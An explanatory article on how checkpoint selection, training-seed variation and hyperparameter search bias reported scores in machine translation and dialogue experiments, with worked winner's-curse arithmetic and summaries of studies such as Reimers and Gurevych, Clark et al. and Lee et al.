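# Checkpoint selection, seed averaging and hyperparameter search: how they shape reported results in text-generation experiments

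## How a text-generation experiment becomes one reported number

In text generation, a machine-learning model writes text, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Most such models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers who propose a new way to build or train such a model usually support the proposal with an experiment. They train one model the new way and another the old way (the baseline), have both write text for the same inputs, and score the results. The table in their paper then gives one score per method, and the method with the higher score is considered better.

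Researchers make many choices before they report a score. They save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and pick one. Training also uses random numbers, so following the same recipe twice produces two models with different scores. Researchers also try many values for settings such as the learning rate. The choice of checkpoint, the random numbers and the settings can each change a score by as much as the difference between the two methods being compared.

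A hypothetical team wants to know whether its new training method for German-to-English translation beats the standard one. The two methods are equally good, but the team does not know this.

### One run and its checkpoints

The team has a large collection of German sentences, each paired with a human English translation called the reference. Most of the pairs form the training set, which the model learns from. A few thousand form the validation set, which the team uses to make choices. Another few thousand form the test set, which the team should use only to compute the score it reports.

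A run is one complete training of a model, with fixed settings and one training seed. The training seed is a number that starts the random number generator, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. During the run, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few thousand steps. A run might save twenty checkpoints, and the last is the final checkpoint, which the team can use without having to select one.

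To see how training is going, the team computes the validation loss of each checkpoint. For every German sentence $x_i$ in the validation set, the model reads the reference translation from left to right and at each position gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, $y_{i,t}$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities over all $N$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_t \log p(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

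Papers often report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity increases with the loss, so both rank checkpoints in the same order, as Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) point out in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

Checkpoint selection is the choice of which of the twenty checkpoints to keep and report. A common rule is to keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Early stopping ends the run once a validation score has gone a set number of checks without improving. This saves computing time, but a run that ends at checkpoint 9 leaves no later checkpoints to choose from. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares early stopping with training to the end and choosing afterwards. In its guide to training deep-learning models, Google recommends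 choosing afterwards because the best checkpoint is often not the last, particularly when validation performance has levelled off and only fluctuates. In that case, though, the best of the twenty is best partly by chance, and another run will peak at a different checkpoint.

Still, researchers have to choose when to evaluate their models, because the timing can decide a comparison. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, tracked small code-writing models through 40 epochs (passes over the training data) with three seeds. Two of the models swapped places on validation loss twice, so a comparison at a single epoch could have favored either one. The second swap came from overfitting, as one model's validation loss worsened while the other's held steady.

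### Why the loss and the metric can disagree

Users of a translation system care about the translations, and the validation loss never looks at one. For that the team needs a generation metric, a score computed on text that the model itself produces. The classic metric for translation is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences the output shares with the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

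Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference. The middle factor penalises translations that are too short.

The team needs a decoding rule to produce the text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each step. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

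The loss and BLEU thus test the model in different situations. In training and when the loss is computed, the model predicts each word from the human translator's words so far. When it generates, it continues its own words, so one wrong word leaves it with a prefix unlike those it trained on, and errors can pile up from there. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard account of this problem and called it exposure bias. The loss also scores each word separately, whereas BLEU scores whole outputs.

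Even at a single position, the model with the lower loss can produce the worse output. Suppose model A gives the right word a probability of 0.45 and a particular wrong word 0.50. Model B gives the right word only 0.35 but spreads the rest over dozens of words, none above 0.10. Model A has the lower loss ($-\ln 0.45 = 0.80$ against $-\ln 0.35 = 1.05$), but under greedy decoding it produces the wrong word and B produces the right one.

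Overconfidence has a similar effect. A reference token adds 2.3 to the sum inside the loss if the model gives it probability 0.1, and 6.9 if the model gives it 0.001. If the same wrong token has the highest probability in both cases, greedy decoding makes the same mistake. Validation loss can therefore rise late in training as the model becomes more confident, even while its translations stay as good as they were or improve.

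The decoding rule also affects the reported number, but not the loss. Ranzato and colleagues wrote that beam search usually adds one or two BLEU points with the same weights. A wider beam does not always help. Xie's practical guide *Neural Text Generation* (2017) warned that a beam of 16 candidates may give worse output than a beam of 8. It also advised practitioners to score several of the last checkpoints on the metric they cared about, since checkpoints with similar validation losses could differ a good deal in final performance.

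If the team decodes by sampling, one more random number enters. The evaluation seed fixes which outputs the finished model happens to draw when the team scores it. Changing the evaluation seed leaves the weights alone, whereas changing the training seed produces another model. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on teaching small models to solve hard problems, shows how far apart the two effects can be. Three training seeds of one recipe scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Repeated evaluation seeds on one fixed checkpoint typically moved the score by about 0.006 on the larger test sets. An error bar over evaluation seeds describes one particular model, and a claim about a method needs the spread over training seeds. Greedy decoding offers no error bar of this sort at all, because in principle it returns the same number every time. (In practice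 it may not quite: the same paper found small differences between repeated greedy evaluations, which came from the way the inference server batches requests.)

### The arithmetic of picking a winner

The imaginary team now tunes its new method by searching over hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the dropout rate. Each combination of settings that the team trains or scores is a trial, and the number of trials it allows itself is the search budget. A tool such as Vizier, Optuna or Ray Tune can propose the trials and return the best one. The team runs 20 trials of the new method and trains one baseline model with the settings from an earlier paper.

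Remember that the two methods are equally good. Let both average 30.0 BLEU, let scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.4, and let the 20 settings make no real difference. The baseline's expected score is then 30.0. The new method's expected score is higher, because the team reports the highest of 20 draws and not a typical one. For $k$ independent, normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is

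$$E[\max] = \mu + \sigma\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from the standard normal distribution. No simple formula gives $m_k$ for every $k$, but tables do. One from the University of Washington lists 1.163 for five draws and 1.867 for twenty, and the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* goes on to 2.508 for a hundred.

| Trials $k$ | $m_k$ | Expected best score in the example |
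|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.00 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 30.47 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 30.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 31.00 |

With 20 trials, the new method appears to gain about 0.75 BLEU, all of it produced by the search. Statisticians call this excess *selection bias*, or the *winner's curse*. It is the amount by which a chosen winner's score overstates what it would score on fresh data or in a fresh run. The same law applies to auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers bidders who estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them. The highest bidder has the largest error and overestimates the value by $\sigma m_k$ on average.

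Because the 21 runs are equally good, the single baseline run has the highest score only one time in 21. Averaging the baseline over many runs makes it even less likely to win. If the team had averaged over enough runs to bring its score to exactly 30.0, all 20 trials would have to score below 30.0 for the baseline to win, which happens about once in a million experiments. *Decision System Engineering* gives the same result for ten bidders, where one with a perfect estimate wins about one contest in five hundred.

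The example assumes that all settings are equally good and that their scores are independent, which makes it harsher than many real searches. Real settings differ in quality, so part of what a search gains is a better setting. Scores may also be correlated, as they often are for consecutive checkpoints of one run, which share most of their history. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the shared variation doesn't affect which score is highest, and the expected excess shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_k$. At $\rho = 0.75$, the excess is half as large. But it is never negative, and it grows with the number of attempts, which is why *Show Your Work* (2019) estimates the expected best score for each search budget instead of one best score for all.

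A standard deviation of 0.4 is realistic. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports standard deviations between training seeds of 0.62 to 0.97 points on chrF++, a metric that compares outputs with references mostly by character sequences. chrF++ points are not equivalent to BLEU points, though both scales run to 100. The paper concludes that a difference of about one point between single runs is uninterpretable.

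### Luck in the validation set and luck in the weights

How much of the 0.75 survives when the team moves to the test set depends on where the luck came from. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, separated a model, meaning one particular set of weights, from a learning approach, meaning the whole recipe that produced it. They wrote a model's validation score as its true performance plus an error that arises because the validation set is finite. The true performance in turn varies from run to run around the recipe's average. Putting the two together gives

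$$S = \mu + W + V$$

where $\mu$ is the recipe's average, $W$ is luck in the trained weights (this run happened to end in a better place than most), and $V$ is luck in the validation set (its sentences happened to suit this model).

If $W$ has a standard deviation of 0.32 BLEU and $V$ has one of 0.24, their variances add up to $0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16$, which gives the total standard deviation of 0.4 in the example. Real differences between the models account for $0.1024/0.16 = 0.64$ of the variance, a share that *Decision System Engineering* calls the reliability of the score. With normal distributions, the winner's excess divides in the same proportion, so on average 0.48 of the 0.75 points come from luck in the weights and 0.27 from luck in the validation set.

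| What the team scores | Expected BLEU |
|---|---|
| The winning model, on the validation set | 30.75 |
| The same model, on the test set | 30.48 |
| A new run with the winning settings, on the test set | 30.00 |

A held-out test set removes the bias that comes from luck in the validation set but not the bias that comes from luck in the weights, though many people regard it as sufficient protection. The winning model really is better than the others the team trained, so anyone who downloads it will get good translations. But that advantage comes from lucky weights rather than the method, so a reader who trains a model with the published recipe should expect a score of 30.0.

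Reimers and Gurevych tested how often comparing two methods by their best runs misleads people. They took one neural network for labelling words in sentences, an LSTM (a recurrent design common at the time), and trained it 100,000 times with different seeds on each of seven tasks. They then split the runs into two groups and treated the groups as rival methods. When they picked the best of 50 runs from each group on validation data and compared the two winners on the test set, a standard significance test found a difference in 9% to 29% of cases, depending on the task. A sound procedure should do so in about 5%. The significance test was working properly, since the two winning models often did differ, but a difference between two models did not show a difference between two methods. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the scores of 25 runs from each group, the rate of false findings fell to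 about 5% on every task.

Their data also suggest that a reliability of 0.64 is optimistic. Across runs, the rank correlation between validation and test scores ranged from roughly zero to 0.42. If the two sets are about equally noisy, that correlation is a rough estimate of the reliability, so less than half of the variation in validation scores carried over to test scores on all seven tasks. The study is from 2018 and covers word labelling, where scores behave differently from BLEU, so the exact share should not be applied to translation.

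### What averaging repairs

The obvious remedy for luck in the weights is to train each method several times and report the mean. If single runs vary with standard deviation $s$, the mean of $n$ runs has variance $s^2/n$. The difference between two such means has the sum of both variances, $2s^2/n$, and so a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

With three runs of each method, a common choice, the standard error of the gap in the example is $0.4\sqrt{2/3} = 0.33$ BLEU. Two equally good methods will show a gap larger than that about one time in three. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap would have to reach 0.64 BLEU if the team knew $s$ beforehand, or about 0.9 if it had to estimate $s$ from the same six scores. With eight runs each, the standard error is 0.2, so a gap of 0.4 BLEU is two standard errors.

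The formula fits real scores well. Reimers and Gurevych compared the average scores of two identical methods and measured the value that 95% of the gaps stay below. In detecting events in news text, this value, in points of F1 (an accuracy measure), shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of runs $n$ grew.

| Runs per method | Measured gap | Predicted from the single-run gap |
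|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | – |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even twenty runs of each leave a gap of nearly one point between a method and itself.

Averaging over seeds reduces random error but not a bias that every run shares. Suppose a team trains a baseline and a new method with several seeds each. For the baseline, it reports each run's final checkpoint. For the new method, it computes test BLEU for all twenty checkpoints of each run and keeps the highest score. Suppose also that the twenty checkpoints are equally good, but their test scores vary around the run's expected score with a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU because each happens to get different test sentences right. Picking the highest then adds $1.87 \times 0.2 = 0.37$ BLEU to each run's score on average. The expected bias in the mean is also 0.37, whether the team averages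 three runs or a hundred.

More runs make the false gain look more convincing. With three runs of each method, it is about as large as the standard error, and a cautious reader would dismiss it. With a hundred, the standard error drops to about 0.05, so the false gain is about seven standard errors from zero and would pass any standard significance test.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines comparisons of AutoML systems, which choose and tune models automatically. The reported score of one system, Orcetra, was the highest of $K$ evaluations on the test set. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the inflation expected from taking that maximum. The 78% is probably somewhat too high, because the paper estimates the inflation as $\tau\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $\tau$ is the scatter between candidates, and this approximation is too large when $K$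 is small. For twenty candidates it gives $2.45\tau$, while the exact value is $1.87\tau$. The paper also points out that the bias grows with $K$, and $K$ grows with computing time, so a system with this flaw will appear to make better use of extra computing than it does.

The team can avoid this by choosing each run's checkpoint on the validation set and computing test BLEU once per run, on that checkpoint. Any gain that remains in the average is then a fair estimate of what the recipe delivers, because checkpoint selection is part of the recipe and anyone who repeats it will select the same way. The baseline needs the same selection procedure and the same number of checkpoints to choose from.

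## Machine translation: stopping on loss, choosing on BLEU

A translation team that saves its test set for the final score can choose a checkpoint by validation loss or validation BLEU. In 2017, a group at the University of Edinburgh used both in every run, the loss to decide when to stop training and BLEU to choose the checkpoint.

### What BLEU counts

BLEU measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday" and the model writes "the committee meets again on Monday". The reference contains five of the model's six words, three of its five word pairs, one of its four triples ("again on Monday") and none of its three four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four shares together, so the sentence scores zero, although a reader would accept it. To avoid this, BLEU adds up the matches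 over the whole test set before multiplying. A BLEU score therefore describes a few thousand translations together and means very little for a single one.

A single bad sentence can still lower a system's BLEU score substantially. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took the output of a Japanese-to-English system from the 2020 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and replaced its last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. They also scored the unaltered output after common text clean-up steps, such as lowercasing and splitting off punctuation, and got scores from 25.5 to 27.8. BLEU scores from two papers are comparable only if both teams prepared the text the same way, which is why SacreBLEU, a standard scoring program, exists.

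### The Edinburgh rule

*The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues, 2017) describes the recurrent neural networks that the team entered in the 2017 contest for 12 translation directions. They saved a checkpoint every 10,000 updates and computed its cross-entropy loss on the validation set. They stopped each run after ten consecutive checkpoints without a new minimum, which was 100,000 updates past the lowest loss. Then they kept the checkpoint with the best validation BLEU.

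They stated the rule in one sentence without defending it, but the reason is probably that the loss is less noisy than BLEU. The loss depends on the probability of every token, so it tends to change smoothly. Popel and Bojar (2018), in *Training Tips for the Transformer Model*, plotted BLEU for hourly checkpoints of English-to-Czech models and found that it fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. If a team stopped on BLEU, the next ten checkpoints could fail to beat a lucky early score, and the run would end while the model was still improving. Stopping on the loss makes that less likely.

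Choosing on BLEU guards against keeping a checkpoint that has low validation loss but translates less well than its neighbors. Translation quality can keep rising after the loss reaches its minimum, and the ten extra save-points provide later checkpoints to choose from. However, the team must translate the whole validation set for every checkpoint it compares.

Stopping training and choosing a checkpoint both rely on the same validation set, which has to resemble the text the system will translate. For Chinese and English, Sennrich and colleagues first validated on 2,000 sentences of news commentary. Some runs converged and began to overfit that set, so the team switched to the contest's development data and continued training until those runs converged again.

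In a companion paper from the same group, loss sometimes improved when BLEU did not. Miceli Barone, Helcl and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation*, used the same rule to compare deeper and shallower networks, and reported BLEU on three later test sets. Every deeper decoder (the part of the network that writes the translation) lowered the loss, but the effect on BLEU ranged from a decrease to a gain of about 0.6 points. When they added deep decoders to their best deep encoder, the loss generally improved again but BLEU mostly did not. They suspected that deep decoders handle subtle points of the target language that BLEU's four-word matches miss. If they were right, the loss was the better guide in this case.

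### Where the loss ranks models correctly

Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, measured the agreement directly. They used log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed, and compared three families of models:

- Transformers, which write one token at a time and take earlier tokens into account.
- Latent-variable models with a Gaussian prior. These first choose a set of hidden numbers for the sentence and then write all its words at once, which is much faster. The prior is the distribution from which the hidden numbers come, and here it is a simple bell curve.
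- Latent-variable models with a flow prior, where a further network bends the bell curve into a more flexible shape.

The five tasks were English–German and English–Romanian, each in both directions, and German-to-English translation of talks. Training sets ranged from 197,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs.

On English-to-German, Lee and colleagues computed the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU across the checkpoints of one model from each family. It was 0.926 for the Transformer, 0.831 for the Gaussian model and 0.678 for the flow model. These correlations are high, but they probably overstate how useful the loss is for picking checkpoints. Both scores improve quickly early in a run, which can produce a high correlation even if they rank the last few checkpoints differently, and those are the ones a team has to choose between.

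Finished models of the same family also lined up well. The Transformers had the same order on log-likelihood and BLEU in every task, although there were at most three sizes to put in order. Across families the agreement disappeared, as some of the English-to-German results show:

| Model | Loss | BLEU | Loss after distillation | BLEU after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 1.44 | 28.18 | 2.19 | 27.86 |
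| Transformer, big | 1.35 | 29.39 | 2.13 | 28.29 |
| Gaussian prior, large | 1.47 | 17.33 | 2.24 | 25.53 |
| Flow prior, base | 1.23 | 18.57 | 2.05 | 21.82 |

The flow model had the lowest loss in the table but scored almost 11 BLEU points below the big Transformer. On all five tasks, the base flow model had a lower loss than every Transformer but scored 5 to 11 points below the best Transformer. Lee and colleagues did not determine the cause. One possibility they raised is that finding a good output is harder with latent-variable models, so a model may assign sensible probabilities and still fail to produce its best translation.

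The last two columns concern distillation, where the team replaced the human translations in the training data with a Transformer's translations of the same sentences. These are more regular and easier to learn. The Gaussian model gained 8 BLEU, but its loss on human translations got much worse. Across checkpoints the correlations turned negative: −0.758 for the Transformer, −0.897 for the Gaussian model and −0.873 for the flow model. This is probably because, as training goes on, the model gives more probability to the Transformer's wording and less to the different wording a human chose. On such a run the Edinburgh rule would end training too early, because the loss would reach its minimum while BLEU was still climbing.

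So a team can use the loss to guide a training run, or to rank similar models trained on human translations, but not to show that a new kind of model translates better than an old kind. Even within one family, a small improvement in loss may not improve BLEU at all, as happened with the Edinburgh decoders.

### Averaging the weights of several checkpoints

Many translation teams avoid depending on a single checkpoint. In checkpoint averaging, they take $K$ checkpoints of one run and average each weight across them:

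$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

Averaging several checkpoints produces one model of the usual size. According to Popel and Bojar, the team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 recommended averaging the last 20 checkpoints, saved ten minutes apart. Popel and Bojar got slightly better results with checkpoints saved an hour apart. Averaging usually added about 0.2 BLEU, and more than 1 in some set-ups, and it reduced the fluctuation between checkpoints. Their best model, an average of eight checkpoints, scored 23.8 BLEU on the 2017 English-to-Czech test set, against 22.8 for Edinburgh's winning entry.

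Teams still have to decide which checkpoints to average. The system in *Fine-tuning on Clean Data for End-to-End Speech Translation* (2018) averaged those of its last ten checkpoints that were within 0.5 validation BLEU of the best. *Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation* (Gao, Herold and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways to choose. When the most recent $K$ checkpoints were averaged, BLEU rose at first as $K$ grew, then fell once the average included poor early ones. When the $K$ checkpoints with the lowest validation perplexity were averaged, the result hardly depended on $K$.

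They also tried weighting each checkpoint by its perplexity $P_k$, with weights proportional to $P_k^{-\tau}$. At $\tau = 0$ this is the plain average, and at very large $\tau$ it is the single best checkpoint, so selection and averaging are two ends of one scale. With $\tau = 100$, a checkpoint with perplexity 5.1 gets about 14% of the weight of one with perplexity 5.0. None of the refinements beat the plain average by much. For three good checkpoints, nearly every mixture scored about the same unless one of them had almost all the weight. (Gao and colleagues plotted test BLEU throughout. They argued that this was acceptable because they wanted to understand the method and were not competing for a top score.)

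Checkpoint averaging produces the model that gets scored, and that model never existed during training. The twenty averaged checkpoints count as one observation of the method because they all come from one run. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in when training stops, but it does not show how a second run would turn out. A team that averages checkpoints only for its new method also gives that method an unearned advantage of about 0.2 BLEU.

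Popel and Bojar also resumed one run twice from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. Averaging the weights of the two copies helped a little more. The copies were only partly independent, because they shared all their training up to that checkpoint.

Ensembling is a different technique, in which the system keeps several models separate and averages their predictions for each word. Sennrich and colleagues distinguished between ensembles of the last checkpoints of one run and ensembles of independently trained models, which take more compute to train but are likely to be more diverse.

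### From one run to three

Translation researchers worried about random variation between runs before neural networks took over the field. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, studied the older statistical systems, which combined scores from several components. An optimizer searched, partly at random, for the component weights that gave the highest BLEU on a development set. In most papers, researchers ran the optimizer once per system.

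Clark and colleagues ran the optimizer 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English systems. Earlier research suggested that the second system in each pair was better, and over all the repetitions it was, by 1.5 BLEU in Chinese and 0.2 in German. The standard deviation of test BLEU between repetitions was 0.4 to 0.5 for the Chinese systems and 0.1 to 0.2 for the German ones. Scores varied less on the development set, which the optimizer tuned on, so a team that looked only at that set would have underestimated the variation.

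They then ran significance tests on single repetitions that they had deliberately chosen. The $p$-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good.

| Repetitions compared | Chinese–English $p$ | German–English $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky baseline, unlucky new system | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Unlucky baseline, lucky new system | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

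The same two systems could look indistinguishable or clearly different. Clark and colleagues advised researchers to repeat the optimization at least three times, and more often for subtle effects. Three runs would not have been enough for their German systems. With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.13 BLEU, and the true gap was only 0.2. Clark and colleagues also suspected that researchers tended to trust only gains above 1 BLEU partly because they sensed, without saying so, that smaller gains often failed to reproduce.

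Neural systems brought more randomness, since every weight depends on the training seed. Denkowski and Neubig (2017), in *Stronger Baselines for Trustable Results in Neural Machine Translation*, followed Clark and colleagues and averaged BLEU over three independent training runs. They stopped each run based on validation perplexity, not BLEU, after 20 evaluations without improvement. Their main concern was the bias from weak baselines, which averaging cannot remove. They added each of four published techniques to a basic system and to a strong one, which used a better training schedule, split rare words into pieces and combined three runs in an ensemble.

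| Technique | English–French, basic | English–French, strong | Czech–English, basic | Czech–English, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | +0.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Data bootstrapping | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

Denkowski and Neubig tried pre-translation only on systems that split words into pieces, so its "basic" gain is over a basic system of that kind. All four techniques helped the basic systems. Only data bootstrapping, which adds short phrase pairs to the training data, helped the strong system in both languages, and in French by just 0.1 BLEU. Each ensemble combined all three of its training runs into one system, so that 0.1 is a difference between two single scores, not two averages. The negative entries in the "strong" columns have the same weakness. Still, it is hard to attribute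 the disappearance of two French gains, of 0.6 and 0.7, to chance alone. Denkowski and Neubig plausibly explained some of it by noting that lexicon bias helps with rare words, which the strong system already handled.

Many papers skipped even significance testing, an older safeguard that takes less computation. Marie and colleagues read 769 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020, all comparing at least two translation systems. The share that tested for significance peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% compared their own scores with numbers copied from earlier papers. The usual significance tests can't be run on copied scores without the translations behind them.

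None of the survey's six questions covered whether a team had trained its systems more than once, and the usual significance tests would not reveal it. They resample or shuffle test sentences, so they estimate how much the gap depends on those sentences. Libovický (2021) reported in *Machine Translation Weekly 94* that Kenneth Heafield called such testing misleading at the 2021 WMT conference, because with a large enough test set every difference becomes significant, whatever the randomness of training. Tom Kocmi answered with evidence that the tests do help to predict whether human judges will prefer one system. Kocmi's evidence concerns finished systems, while Heafield's objection concerns the methods behind them.

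### A checkpoint chosen on the test set

Some teams have used test-set scores to choose checkpoints. Abdulmumin, Galadanci and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Approach for Improved Low Resource Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–German models on about 153,000 sentence pairs and used BLEU on a development set to decide when to stop. They then scored the saved checkpoints on the test set to find the best one "on an unseen data". This makes the test set a second validation set and biases the selected checkpoint's test score upward.

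The size of the effect depends on how much the checkpoints vary. The paper partly corrects for it by also reporting an average of the last eight checkpoints, which involves no picking by score. The baseline, trained for 80,000 steps with a checkpoint every 5,000, scored 10.03 BLEU with its best checkpoint and 10.25 with the average. The team's iterative method scored 24.03 and 24.27, a gain of 14 BLEU that picking among sixteen checkpoints can't explain. However, the closest rival method scored 23.72 and 23.89, and choosing on the test set can by itself produce a lead of about 0.3 to 0.4. Both methods were selected and averaged in the same way, so much of the bias should cancel, but it would take repeated runs to tell whether the remaining lead is real. The averaged scores are the better basis for comparing the methods.

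### Learned metrics in 2025 and 2026

Recent teams often choose checkpoints and report results with learned metrics instead of BLEU, and the best known of these is COMET. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET uses a multilingual neural network to turn the source sentence, the model's translation and the reference into vectors. A second network then uses these vectors to predict the score a human judge would give. COMET can therefore give credit for "meets" where the reference has "will meet". The thesis switches from BLEU to COMET partway through because COMET agrees better with human judges.

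*Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) uses COMET to select a system in two stages. The first stage scores every checkpoint on at most 400 utterances and ranks them by average COMET on partial and complete audio. The second runs the top two on a separate development set at nine confidence thresholds, which control how sure the model must be before it commits to a translation. It discards any candidate whose COMET on complete audio is more than 0.5 below the original model's, then keeps the one with the best average COMET over a range of allowed delays. Like the Edinburgh group's method, this pairs a measure that needs little compute with one that needs more and is closer to actual use. However, it does not use the loss in the ranking.

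Learned metrics often agree. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares translation models with the general Gemma 3 models they came from. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the error score MetricX fell from 4.86 to 3.60 and COMET rose from 81.6 to 83.5. But learned metrics can disagree sharply when the systems are of different kinds, much as loss and BLEU did for Lee and colleagues. In the English-to-Czech part of the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a specialized system called Yolu beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.651 to 0.633 on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, but Gemini won by 91.5 to 78.6 when GPT-4.1 graded the translations.

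The ranking does not explain the disagreement. One possible cause is that systems trained or selected on a learned metric become fitted to its particular biases, which related metrics share. Libovický noted in 2021 that all the good metrics seemed to be based on the same language model. A team that chooses checkpoints on COMET would do better to also report a different type of metric.

Checkpoint selection matters most where training can go badly wrong. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes models that learn from an automatic reward, without human translations. On Yoruba, the final checkpoint scored 3.43 chrF++ points below the model before fine-tuning, while the best checkpoint scored 0.11 above it. On Tibetan, training without early stopping collapsed completely, ending below 2.0 points. The paper calls checkpoint selection a necessary safeguard, and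 these results support that. The 0.11 gain on Yoruba is less convincing, since it is far smaller than the spread between training seeds in the Romanized Nepali study.

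## Dialogue and instruction tuning: output quality after the validation-loss minimum

A translation has to keep the meaning of its source sentence, but a reply in a conversation is much less constrained. "What did you do today?" has thousands of good answers, yet the validation loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the one answer in the data. Several teams that train chatbots have found that replies keep improving, at least on their metrics, long after the loss reaches its minimum.

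### Seventeen metrics at two checkpoints

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, tried to make chatbots less dull. Chatbots of the time fell back on replies such as "I don't know", and the team blamed training data in which such replies follow all sorts of utterances. They measured how generic a reply $t$ is by the entropy of the utterances $s_i$ that come before it in the data:

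$$H(t) = -\sum_i p(s_i \mid t)\,\log_2 p(s_i \mid t)$$

A reply that always follows the same utterance has an entropy of 0, and one that follows three different utterances once each has an entropy of 1.58. The team removed every pair whose reply had an entropy above 1, which cut about 7% of DailyDialog, a collection of 13,000 everyday conversations. They trained one Transformer on the full data and one on the filtered data, then scored both on the same unfiltered test set. They also tried eight other filters, which used the entropy of the preceding utterance instead of the reply, or grouped similar sentences first.

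Researchers normally score a model at its validation-loss minimum. In experiments by Csaky and colleagues, the minimum came after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps, but most metrics kept improving until about step 100,000. These metrics then levelled off and had not fallen by step 300,000, roughly 640 epochs into the run. The team therefore reported all 17 metrics twice, at the loss minimum and after 150 epochs. The table shows six of the 17 for the model trained on unfiltered data and the model trained without generic replies. BLEU-1 counts matching single words, and BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words.

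| Metric | Unfiltered, loss minimum | Filtered, loss minimum | Unfiltered, 150 epochs | Filtered, 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (words) | 8.6 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| BLEU-1 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 |
| BLEU-4 | 11.9 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Similarity of reply to reference | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| Similarity of reply to input | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.589 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.0290 | 0.0266 | 0.0465 | 0.0438 |

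At the validation-loss minimum, the filter improved 16 of the 17 metrics and raised BLEU-4 by 23%. After 150 epochs, it improved 14 and raised BLEU-4 by only 4%. Its gain shrank on every metric it had improved at the minimum. Training the unfiltered model for longer raised its BLEU-4 by 19.6 points, about seven times the filter's gain at the loss minimum.

For some of the other filters, the choice of checkpoint decides whether the filter helps. Removing pairs with a high-entropy preceding utterance lowered all four BLEU scores slightly at the loss minimum and raised all four after 150 epochs. Removing clusters of similar generic replies raised BLEU-1 by 1.1 points at the minimum and lowered it by 0.9 at the later checkpoint. The paper covers one training run per filter, so differences of this size may be just noise between runs.

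The team doubted the later scores and wrote that further research would have to show whether the overfitted model's replies were better or the metrics wrongly favored such models. They suspected that many inputs occurred in both the training and the test data. Their results give another reason for doubt, because replies drawn at random from the training set scored 12.5 BLEU-4, more than the 11.9 of the unfiltered Transformer at its loss minimum.

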